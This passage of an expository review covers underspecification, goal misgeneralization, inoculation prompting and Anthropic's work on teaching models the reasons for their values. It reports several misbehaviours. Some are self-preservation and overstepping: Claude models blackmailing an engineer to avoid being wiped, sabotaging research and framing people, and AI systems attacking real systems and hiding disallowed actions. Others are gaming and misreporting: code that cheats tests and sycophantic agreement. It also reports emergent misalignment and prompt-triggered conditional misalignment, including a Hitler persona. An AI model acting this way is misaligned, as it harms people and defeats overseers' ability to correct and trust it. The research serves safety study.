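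The photographs also don't determine whether the program should go by the animal or the ground. Someone who wanted to sort pictures by habitat could have used the same 200 examples. The rule the program learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to favor some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

### Equal scores, different behavior

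D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The word applies here to the rule that a whole training set conveys, where elsewhere it describes a single request. Lee and colleagues write the set of equally good models as

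$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains every rule the model could learn, $p$ is the source of the training data, $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the average error of rule $f$ on data from that source, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The animal rule and the ground rule both belong to this set even when $\varepsilon = 0$, so more test data from $p$ can't separate them.

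D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves the training score. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgment, which may rest on information missing from the picture, so a classifier that ignored them could score worse in training. When a training procedure is underspecified, the intended rule scores as well as any other, but training may still produce a different one.

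The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on a large photograph collection called ImageNet to find out how often this happens. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting values. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

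Medical models showed a similar pattern. The team trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting values of the last training stage. The copies differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they show that the copies differed but not what rule each had learned. Experiments with small language models are more informative. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right either by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by following English grammar and moving the main clause's auxiliary.

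The two rules turn the statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the grammatical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Qin and colleagues trained models from 50 random seeds on each of several data mixes. Every model scored 100% on new sentences that fit both rules. On sentences that separated the rules, every run that stabilized ended at either 100% or 0%. The other runs switched back and forth between the rules during training.

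*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports similar clusters among models that classify strings of parentheses. The training strings fit both a counting rule (as many closing as opening parentheses) and a nesting rule (every parenthesis closes properly). The string "())(" satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule. Models that scored perfectly on strings like those in training clustered around different rules on new kinds of strings.

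### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, ambiguous training can produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10.

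In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward itself was correct, since the agent always received it for getting the coin and only for that.

An agent that ignores coins still bumps into some of them, so its success rate alone doesn't show whether it is pursuing them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

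Langosco and colleagues also found that one agent can contain two different wrong goals. Their agent had a part that chose actions and a part that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest at the wall where the coin used to be, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the part that chose actions kept moving the agent right, through the wall, in all 114 cases.

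The team then trained more agents with randomly placed coins in some of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and using it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

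The two percent figure doesn't hold for every game, though. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged it. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

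A small amount of variation may not be enough, because an agent pursuing the wrong goal may lose little reward on average. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels separates the intended goal from the wrong one, and an agent pursuing the wrong goal loses $L$ points on each of those levels. Its average loss is then $\alpha L$. In CoinRun with 2% random placement, that is at most $0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$ points per level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that if separating levels are rare enough, an agent with the wrong goal can come close to the best possible average reward.

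The paper's remedy is to judge the agent by its worst case. In simplified form, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\ell}\ \big[V^{*}(\ell) - V^{\pi}(\ell)\big],$$

where $V^{*}(\ell)$ is the best expected reward anyone could get on level $\ell$ and $V^{\pi}(\ell)$ is what the policy gets. The difference between them is the regret. An agent that runs past coins has high regret on some level, however rarely that level comes up, so this objective rules it out. The paper proves that a policy close to the optimum of this objective is robust to goal misgeneralization. The designer still has to be able to produce separating levels and to reward the agent correctly on them.

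### Withholding the rule and varying the scenery

Moving the coin gives the agent more information about the goal, even though the agent can no longer rely on knowing where the coin is. When the coin is always on the right, the rewards fit both "coin" and "right". Each level with the coin elsewhere is evidence against "right", so the moved coin should not be counted as a success for incomplete training.

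A designer can make the intended rule ambiguous by excluding the training cases that would identify it. This is easy to confuse with a different operation, varying an irrelevant feature so that it no longer predicts reward.

| Setting | Leaving the intended rule open | Varying an irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Animal photographs | Every cow stands on grass | Cows stand on grass, sand and snow |
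| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place in some levels |
| Flight booking | Everyone who writes "Portland" means Maine | Some users mean Oregon, and their calendars show which |
| Effect | The intended rule and at least one other fit the data | Fewer rules fit, ideally only the intended one |

The optimistic prediction that withheld information teaches a model to look for clues depends on variation in the training tasks. The designer hides the city in both versions of the flight booking, but a model earns more reward by checking the calendar only in the varied version. An experiment that compares incomplete training tasks with complete ones therefore needs equal variety in both sets. Otherwise, it may attribute a benefit of variety to the missing information.

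Training data has to vary the particular feature that competes with the intended rule, so the designer has to think of that feature in advance. General variety isn't enough. The software-generated CoinRun levels already differed a great deal in layout, which is why the agent's skill at dodging obstacles carried over so well, but those differences didn't separate the intended goal from the competing one.

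### What decides which rule a model learns

When training data fit more than one rule, simple generalizations about which rule a model will learn haven't held up well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following color over shape. But the maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) generally followed shape more than color.

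Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape, then trained 96 of them further with a second goal object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, a choice it had never faced in training. They scored each object based on the agent's other choices, and in about 90% of new pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

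They also found that agents still valued some features of their first goal after the second stage, even if the second goal didn't share them. If the two goals did share a feature, such as a cross shape, agents came to value that feature more and put much less value on whatever was new about the second goal. Someone who tries to copy productive failure by training a model on an open-ended task and clarifying the goal afterwards may therefore find that the model keeps the rule it learned first. However, these were small agents in simple mazes, and a language model may respond better to a later explanation.

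Training data for another task can also affect which rule a model learns. In Qin and colleagues' grammar experiments, some models had a second task of copying statements. When all the copied statements had a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," the models strongly favored the grammatical rule for questions. When none did, all 50 models failed to learn it. Copying gives no direct evidence about how to form a question, but it seems to have helped because representing the structure of interrupted sentences makes them easier to keep track of, and a model can then use that structure for questions.

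The variety of the copied sentences mattered too. With fewer than five different structures, models memorized the ones they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50, models reliably settled on the grammatical rule. But when the data favored the first-auxiliary rule, greater variety made models settle on that rule instead. So variety led models to learn some general rule, and the content of the data determined which one.

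#### Large language models

Habits from a large language model's earlier training can lead it to learn a much broader rule from fine-tuning than the designer expects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, roughly "behave badly". In conversations unrelated to code, the model began to give malicious advice and argue that AI should enslave humans.

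Harmless examples can have the same effect. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century on other subjects too, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The training data fit "use old bird names" and "it is the 19th century" equally well.

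*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* examines why models learn the broad rule instead of the narrow one. Models can learn the narrow rule, but only with an additional training penalty that keeps their outputs close to those of the original model. Without it, they learn the broad rule, which fits the examples with lower error and holds up better when researchers disturb the model's internal values. The paper also reports that experts in a survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, so a designer who leaves a rule open can't count on predicting how a model will fill it in.

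Even when the examples and the kind of model are the same, fine-tuning can produce different results. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes fine-tuning many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its original training, on insecure code. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction flipped repeatedly over the course of the original training. This resembles D'Amour and colleagues' result with random seeds, except that here the models differed in what they had learned before fine-tuning.

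In these examples, the training data show a wanted and an unwanted trait together, or a narrow trait and a broad one. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods for making only the wanted trait generalize. One is to name the unwanted trait during training.

### Practice at working out the rule

So far, ambiguity looks like something to avoid. The best evidence that it can help comes from the sentence-labeling tasks of Tamkin and colleagues, a set they call AmbiBench. Consider these three labeled sentences from a prompt that doesn't say which of two features counts:

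- "The hawk is in the canyon": X
- "The director is in the museum": Y
- "The hiker is in the meadow": X

After two sentences, X could stand for an animal or an outdoor place. The hiker is a human outdoors, so the third label shows that X stands for an outdoor place.

In the longer prompts, each feature takes either of its two values at random, so any sentence after the first has a one in two chance of settling the question. The probability that $n$ labeled sentences leave both features possible is therefore

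$$P(\text{still ambiguous}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}.$$

That is 1 in 8 after four sentences and less than 1 in 100 after eight. An ideal learner would make almost no mistakes after the first few sentences.

Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters that had not been trained on human feedback. The 272 fine-tuning prompts came from four of the six tasks and contained 4 to 20 labeled sentences each. They then tested the model on 240 prompts from the other two tasks, whose features had never determined a label during fine-tuning. They repeated the experiment so that each pair of tasks was used once for testing.

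In all three versions, the fine-tuned model caught up with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, which had done better than human participants. Over the first eight sentences, the fine-tuned model appeared to do slightly better than text-davinci-002, though it still did worse than the ideal learner.

For comparison, Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned other copies of the model on the same kinds of sentences, but varied only one feature within each prompt. For example, a prompt might mention both animals and humans but only indoor places, so the place could not explain the labels. These copies did not improve at all on the new tasks.

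This counts as learning to learn, or meta-learning, because no fixed rule about sentences works across the training prompts. The relevant feature changes from prompt to prompt, and so does the meaning of X and Y. A model that learned "X means outdoors" would fail on the next prompt. The procedure that works every time is to consider both features, check them against the labels, and drop the one that doesn't fit. It also works for features the model has never had to use before. In the cow example, by contrast, the whole training set involves a single choice between animal and ground, and the model gets no feedback on whether it chose correctly.

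However, the result does not isolate the effect of ambiguity, because the ambiguous prompts combined the two operations that the table of coins and cows separates. The instruction left the rule open, and the irrelevant feature varied so that the labels could rule it out. The comparison prompts did neither, since the irrelevant feature stayed constant. Tamkin and colleagues credit the ambiguity, but one could just as accurately credit practice at rejecting a rival explanation. They did not train a model on prompts whose ambiguity never resolves, which would be closer to a task where the missing information cannot be recovered.

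The new tasks also had the same format as the old ones, with short sentences from similar templates and a choice between X and Y. Text-davinci-002 reached a similar level without this fine-tuning, and Tamkin and colleagues suggest that its ordinary training on human feedback may have included enough ambiguous examples to teach the same skill. If so, a current model might gain less, because it has had far more of that training.

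A model that can work out a rule can't always state it. The researchers showed text-davinci-002 and its successor 20 labeled sentences, then asked what the withheld category was. The models had labeled the sentences well, and they sometimes correctly named the category as religious leaders or proper nouns, but they struggled to name the other features. To report its assumptions to a user, a model needs to be able to both work out the rule and state it.

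Tamkin and colleagues give a practical case where this would matter. They showed text-davinci-002 two requests to create cloud storage for people with Japanese names, each with a command that placed the storage in Japan. They then asked for storage for people with other names. The model sometimes chose another region instead of Japan, and did so far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. A user might easily overlook an error in the region in a long command. Adding one example with a name from a given group nearly eliminated the errors for that group.

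### Keeping several rules in play

A designer who can't make the training data unambiguous can try to keep a model from settling on one rule too early. Lee and colleagues' two-stage method, Diversify and Disambiguate, does this using one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which learns its own rule.

In the first stage, every head has to label the training photographs correctly. The heads also have to give unrelated answers on a second set of photographs, which come from the new setting and have no labels. Leaving out a term that stops a head from giving the same answer to everything, training minimizes

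$$\sum_i \text{error}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j).$$

Here $f_i$ is the rule of head $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. The mutual information $I(f_i, f_j)$ measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. If the objective only rewarded disagreement, a head could use the same feature as another head and give the opposite answer. Exact opposites have high mutual information, so this objective penalizes them. In the cow and camel example, it pushes one head to use the animal and the other to use the ground.

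In the second stage, the method finds the unlabeled photographs that the heads disagree on most, such as a cow on sand, and a person labels a few of them. The head with the most correct answers becomes the final model.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, in which every training picture of a waterbird had water behind it and every picture of a landbird had land behind it. They measured each model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Diversify and Disambiguate reached 82.4%. Two networks trained independently in the usual way reached 34.8%, and using a person's labels to choose between them raised the figure only to 36.0%. The labels helped little because neither network had learned a good alternative. Diversify and Disambiguate did better with four labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128.

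The method did less well on a collection of celebrity faces, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. Another method reached 81.1% when researchers could tune it using labels for the misleading feature, but only 40.6% without them.

Diversify and Disambiguate also needs unlabeled examples for which the competing features predict different labels, and a person who knows the right answers. An agent in *CoinRun* needed less help. It learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any reward there. For a language model that works for a user, the natural way to choose between two readings is to ask the user, though the bird experiment suggests that an answer helps only if the model can act on both readings.

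Another of Lee and colleagues' experiments directly compares resolving ambiguity with avoiding it. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. When the training data contained only these pairs, ordinary training did no better than chance on mixed pairs, such as a zero with a truck, while Diversify and Disambiguate scored over 75%. As the researchers added mixed pairs to the training data, its advantage shrank until the two methods did about equally well.

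## Telling the model what is wanted, and why

Adding mixed pairs makes clear which rule the designer intends, but it requires new examples. A designer who can't get them can keep the ambiguous examples and explain them in the training prompt, which is the opposite of withholding information. In the version researchers have tested most, the prompt explains the examples by asking for the behavior the designer doesn't want.

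### Requesting the unwanted behavior

Suppose an airline has thousands of old bookings in which a clerk read "Portland", chose a city and never mentioned the choice. These records could teach an assistant how to book flights, but they would also teach it to guess silently. Inoculation prompting is a way to use such data without rewriting it:

1. The designer keeps the requests and responses as they are.
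2. The designer adds an instruction to each training request that calls for the unwanted behavior, such as "If the city is unclear, pick one and don't mention it", and fine-tunes the model on the result.
3. Once the model is in use, the designer leaves that instruction out.

The hope is that the model will learn to book flights and will guess only when told to. It would not learn to ask which Portland the user means, because the records contain no such questions. At best, it would keep any tendency it already had to ask.

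In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) recommend changing the instructions to match the feedback when correcting the feedback to match the intended task would cost too much. They tested this in four settings, mostly on small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and trained at least five copies for most comparisons.

| Training responses | Unwanted lesson | Instruction added in training | Result without the instruction |
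|---|---|---|---|
| Code that returns a fixed value to pass the one visible test | Cheat on tests | Make the code work only on that test | With two of four instructions, the model did better than before training |
| Restaurant ratings of 3 or 4 for every review that mentions ambiance, and 0 to 2 for all others | Rate by topic | Give reviews that mention ambiance a higher rating | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
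| Math answers that praise a user who is always right | Agree with wrong answers too | Treat the user's solution as correct | Most such instructions reduced false agreement, often with slightly lower accuracy |
| Persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit | Be toxic | Write a mean reply | Four of five instructions lowered the harassment score |

In the coding setting, every training solution was a cheat, yet the best instructions still improved the model's rate of correct solutions. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model learned Python syntax and got practice following instructions from these examples without learning to cheat.

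The gain depended on what the training instruction said, not merely on using different prompts in training and in use. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write any code in C#, worked much worse, as did telling the model to favor reviews that mentioned food or shoe size when the data favored ambiance. Timing also mattered. Wichers and colleagues tried training on unmodified requests and warning the model against the unwanted behavior only in use. In the restaurant setting, this did substantially worse than even the worst inoculation instruction.

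The method is sensitive to wording, though. In the math setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing instructions that already strongly produce the unwanted behavior before training. The correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it later worked was 0.57 in two settings, 0.69 in a third and 0.90 in the restaurant setting. The rule couldn't be used to choose instructions for the main coding model, which had no earlier training in following instructions and didn't cheat when told to.

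Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, studied which of two traits a model learns when every training example has both. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short math questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, then tested it on general conversation. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both traits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered general requests in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in lowercase Spanish.

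They also trained on an equal mix of Spanish and French answers. The ordinary model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish examples only, the model reliably used French in new conversations.

The same approach reduced the broad misalignment that Betley and colleagues had produced by training on insecure code. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, the model still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. This also worked for two other data sets, including one in which the assistant only expressed odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos.

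### Why naming a habit can keep it from spreading

Tan and colleagues explain these results by surprise. Fine-tuning makes a response $y$ more probable after a request $x$ by minimizing

$$-\log p(y \mid x).$$

Inoculation prompting replaces $x$ with $x'$, the request plus the instruction. If the instruction already makes the response likely, the model has little left to learn from it. For a single word with probability $p$, the training step raises that word's score in proportion to $1 - p$. Suppose a model would begin an answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The instruction reduces the push toward Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. The push toward capital letters stays strong because the instruction doesn't make them more likely.

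Two of the team's experiments support this account. In the first, they compared an instruction that described subtle errors in the code with a placebo that had nearly the same wording but didn't mention errors. Only the real instruction prevented broad misalignment. In the second, they taught a small model to answer in capitals when its prompt named it Alice and in Spanish when its prompt named it Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training, so whether an instruction works as an inoculation depends on the behavior it produces in that particular model.

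Riché and colleagues use an adapter, a small set of extra weights, instead of an instruction. They train it to produce the unwanted trait, attach it to the model, hold it fixed while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard the first. In one test, the training answers were all in French, encoded with a cipher that shifted each letter by an amount depending on its position. No instruction could make the model use this cipher, so inoculation prompting failed. With the adapter, the model learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French words.

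This result makes it doubtful that inoculation works by informing the model of anything. A set of weights that contains no information about the designer's wishes can have the same effect as an instruction. Both supply the unwanted trait from outside, so there is less pressure during training to build the trait into the part of the model that is kept.

### Whether the habit disappears or becomes conditional

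A model that learns to write insecure code when told to be evil may still have learned to be broadly misaligned when given that instruction. Some dependence on the instruction is harmless, since models are supposed to follow instructions. But other, benign prompts might also trigger the misalignment.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with other system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation. Benign prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", led to misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to code. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

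In their most extreme case, some of the training answers match facts about Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. After ordinary fine-tuning on 90 of these among 3,000 harmless examples, models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of replies when asked their name in the same unusual formatting as the 90 examples. The team then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Nine of the ten almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when the team restored the inoculation prompt.

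Restoring the original prompt at least asks the model for a strange character. But the Hitler persona also appeared at substantial rates under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and under "When roleplaying, be funny!" some models never identified as Hitler while others did so in 90% of replies. In the flight example, the same mechanism might bring back the silent guessing if an operator added "If the city is unclear, never pick one". With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under prompts very close to the original, so the size of this problem is hard to predict.

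*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. A prompt brings back more of the suppressed behavior when it puts the network into an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produces. This similarity predicts a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording does. A prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can therefore be a strong trigger if the model represents the two similarly.

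Giving a good reason for the behavior does not avoid the problem. The original study by Betley and colleagues included a version of the insecure code data in which users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The code was identical, but models trained on this version seemed well behaved. Dubiński and colleagues tested such models again with questions framed as class material. GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this framing and almost never without it. GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the framing.

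This problem may be smaller for models trained by reinforcement learning, because they learn from their own responses. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt and then trained it on them. When they restored the prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts with similar or opposite wording no longer triggered misaligned answers. One of two other models showed the same benefit. Including written reasoning in the training responses also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

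Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. They also point out that when a model writes its own attempts after reading a request to cheat, it will try more ways of cheating. This problem doesn't arise when the responses are fixed in advance.

Conditional misalignment also occurs without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues diluted insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, a common remedy that discloses no information to the model. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o seemed almost perfectly aligned in standard tests, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt told it to format them as Python strings. Riché and colleagues found that their basic adapter left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. However, the confidence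 intervals for the average across nine settings were too wide to show how much better adapters are overall.

### Reasons and examples

Besides using inoculation prompts to explain bad responses, a designer can write good responses that include the reasons for them, and Anthropic has tested whether including the reasons helps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) addresses a failure found in older Claude models, which sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In one scenario, an assistant that is about to be wiped discovers an engineer's affair in company emails and can use it for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of trials, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

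The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant never took the harmful action, but this helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses to such scenarios with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation, while the old ones had often just avoided the harmful option.

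| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens, or pieces of words) | Harmful actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, harmful action avoided | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, harmful action avoided and values discussed | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

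The advice data are quite different from the tests. In each conversation, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant talks the problem through with them. The assistant has no tools, takes no action and has nothing at stake. Even so, these data matched the effect of 28 times as much text about test-like scenarios.

The two approaches differ more clearly on other tests. Kutasov and colleagues ran automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehavior in situations unlike the training scenarios. Training directly on test-like cases did not reduce misalignment in these audits, so it mostly made the original test less informative. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior. Anthropic's released models differ in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed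 anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

The advice format alone does not explain the improvement. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better. When the team skipped this step, the rate of harmful actions rose to 19%, barely below the untreated model's rate. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised it only to 2%.

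#### Describing the character directly

Kutasov and colleagues also tried telling the model about its intended character without showing it sample conversations. They had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and other documents that discussed the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behaved well. A model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after it was trained on a large set of these. The constitution doesn't directly mention such blackmail scenarios, and the stories weren't about them, so the model had to apply what it had read to a new case.

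The format mattered even when the content was the same. Kutasov and colleagues turned each document into a conversation in which a user asked about Claude's values and Claude gave the information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the conversations. They suspect that a model learns facts mainly from documents, and that a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may instead teach it that the assistant makes things up.

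A model can know the constitution without adopting it. Models that recalled more of it also tended to blackmail less, which is evidence that they had not merely memorized it. But they still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The improvements lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning on harmless behavior, although the team does not expect these methods to protect a model whose later training rewards cheating. Anthropic has also published a related method, Model Spec Midtraining, which teaches a model its specification before alignment training so that the alignment training generalizes better.

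#### A less hopeful assessment

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) said on behalf of another Anthropic team that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions.

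Lindsey is making a general judgment, not reporting an experiment that compares kinds of training, so it doesn't overturn the result with advice data. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, with test-like scenarios, generalized poorly in the way Lindsey describes. But Anthropic had applied the newer methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 up to May 2026, and probably to later ones. If models with this training still misbehave in real use, the low rates of misbehavior in three fictional scenarios overstate how well the training generalizes.

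### Removing the instructions before training

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which uses a written policy to produce training responses but leaves the policy out of the training prompt. *STAR-1* (2025) describes an open version for safety. The designer sorts requests into eight categories, such as privacy, and writes a policy for each one with an objective and rules for responding. A model reads a request together with the policy for its category, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. The designer then fine-tunes a model on the request, reasoning and answer, without the policy. When the fine-tuned model is used, it has to recall the relevant rules without seeing them.

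One motive is practical. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that a comprehensive policy takes up a lot of space if every request has to include it. The model that reads the policy, called the teacher, can be the model in training or a stronger one. In the 2026 experiments, larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training requests, so the choice of teacher affects the quality of the training data. The paper attributes unsafe behavior after such training to the base model, which is the model before it learned to reason this way.

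Kutasov and colleagues' extra instructions worked much like a short policy, in that they shaped the responses and were removed before training. The reasoning in those responses was an explanation for the reader, whereas deliberative alignment also trains the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

The account based on surprise covers both deleting a good instruction and adding a bad one. A careful response is likely when the prompt contains a policy that calls for it, so training with the policy in place would change the model little. Without the policy, the same response is less expected, and training has to make it part of the model's default behavior. Kutasov and colleagues report another result that fits this account. When they put an instruction to be ruthless before highly ethical responses during training, the responses became more surprising and misalignment fell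 further.

This suggests that designers should keep an instruction in the training prompt if it accounts for an unwanted behavior. If it produces a wanted behavior, they should use it when generating the responses, then leave it out of the training prompt. Leaving it out helps only because the responses still reflect the instruction. Several experiments support this rule, but none tested both parts on the same data.

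### What the comparisons hold constant

The inoculation experiments come closest to varying disclosure alone. Only one instruction changes, and the placebo instructions rule out the effect of merely adding text. The experiment with insecure code and a stated teaching purpose isolates disclosure nearly as well, because only the users' messages differ. But both kinds of experiment only tell the model why a response looks wrong. Neither tests whether a model that is told what the user really wants pursues it in new situations.

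Kutasov and colleagues' results bear more directly on intent, but their comparisons change several things at once. Responses written under the extra instructions gave more reasons, but they may also have shown more honesty and deference, since some of the instructions asked for those qualities. The amount of data does not explain the improvement, because results were similar when the team cut the data sets they rechecked to 8,000 conversations each. More varied data might explain part of it. In a separate experiment, adding descriptions of useless tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety training also improved scores on the harmful-action tests, even though the tool descriptions gave the model no reasons. Isolating the effect of reasons would require training one model with explanations and another with equally long irrelevant text in their place, using the same scenarios and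 final actions.

These teams also didn't measure whether a model became better at noticing missing information, although some of the advice data show an assistant doing so. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defense should be able to affect without human approval. In the training response, the assistant declines to recommend a figure because the answer depends on details of the grid that it doesn't have. It then lists what the architect should find out about an earlier outage before changing the limit. A model could learn from such answers to admit what it doesn't know, or it could learn only to be cautious when asked about human oversight.

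## Hiding rules that the model can discover by acting

An agent in a game can often discover what it doesn't know by trying something and watching the result, whereas the assistant that advised the power grid's architect could only list what it didn't know. The theoretical case for withholding information is strongest when the agent can do this. Every trained agent eventually has to act with incomplete information, in situations its training did not cover. An agent that had complete information throughout training has never practiced acting without it.

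### Why a new environment has a hidden part

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so using the map earns more reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the robot to rely on it. In a new zoo, it might read the map correctly only 80% of the time. Looking through the windows would then work better, but the robot has learned to use the map instead.

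The new zoo's map contains the answer, but a robot that can't be sure of reading it is in much the same position as one without a map.

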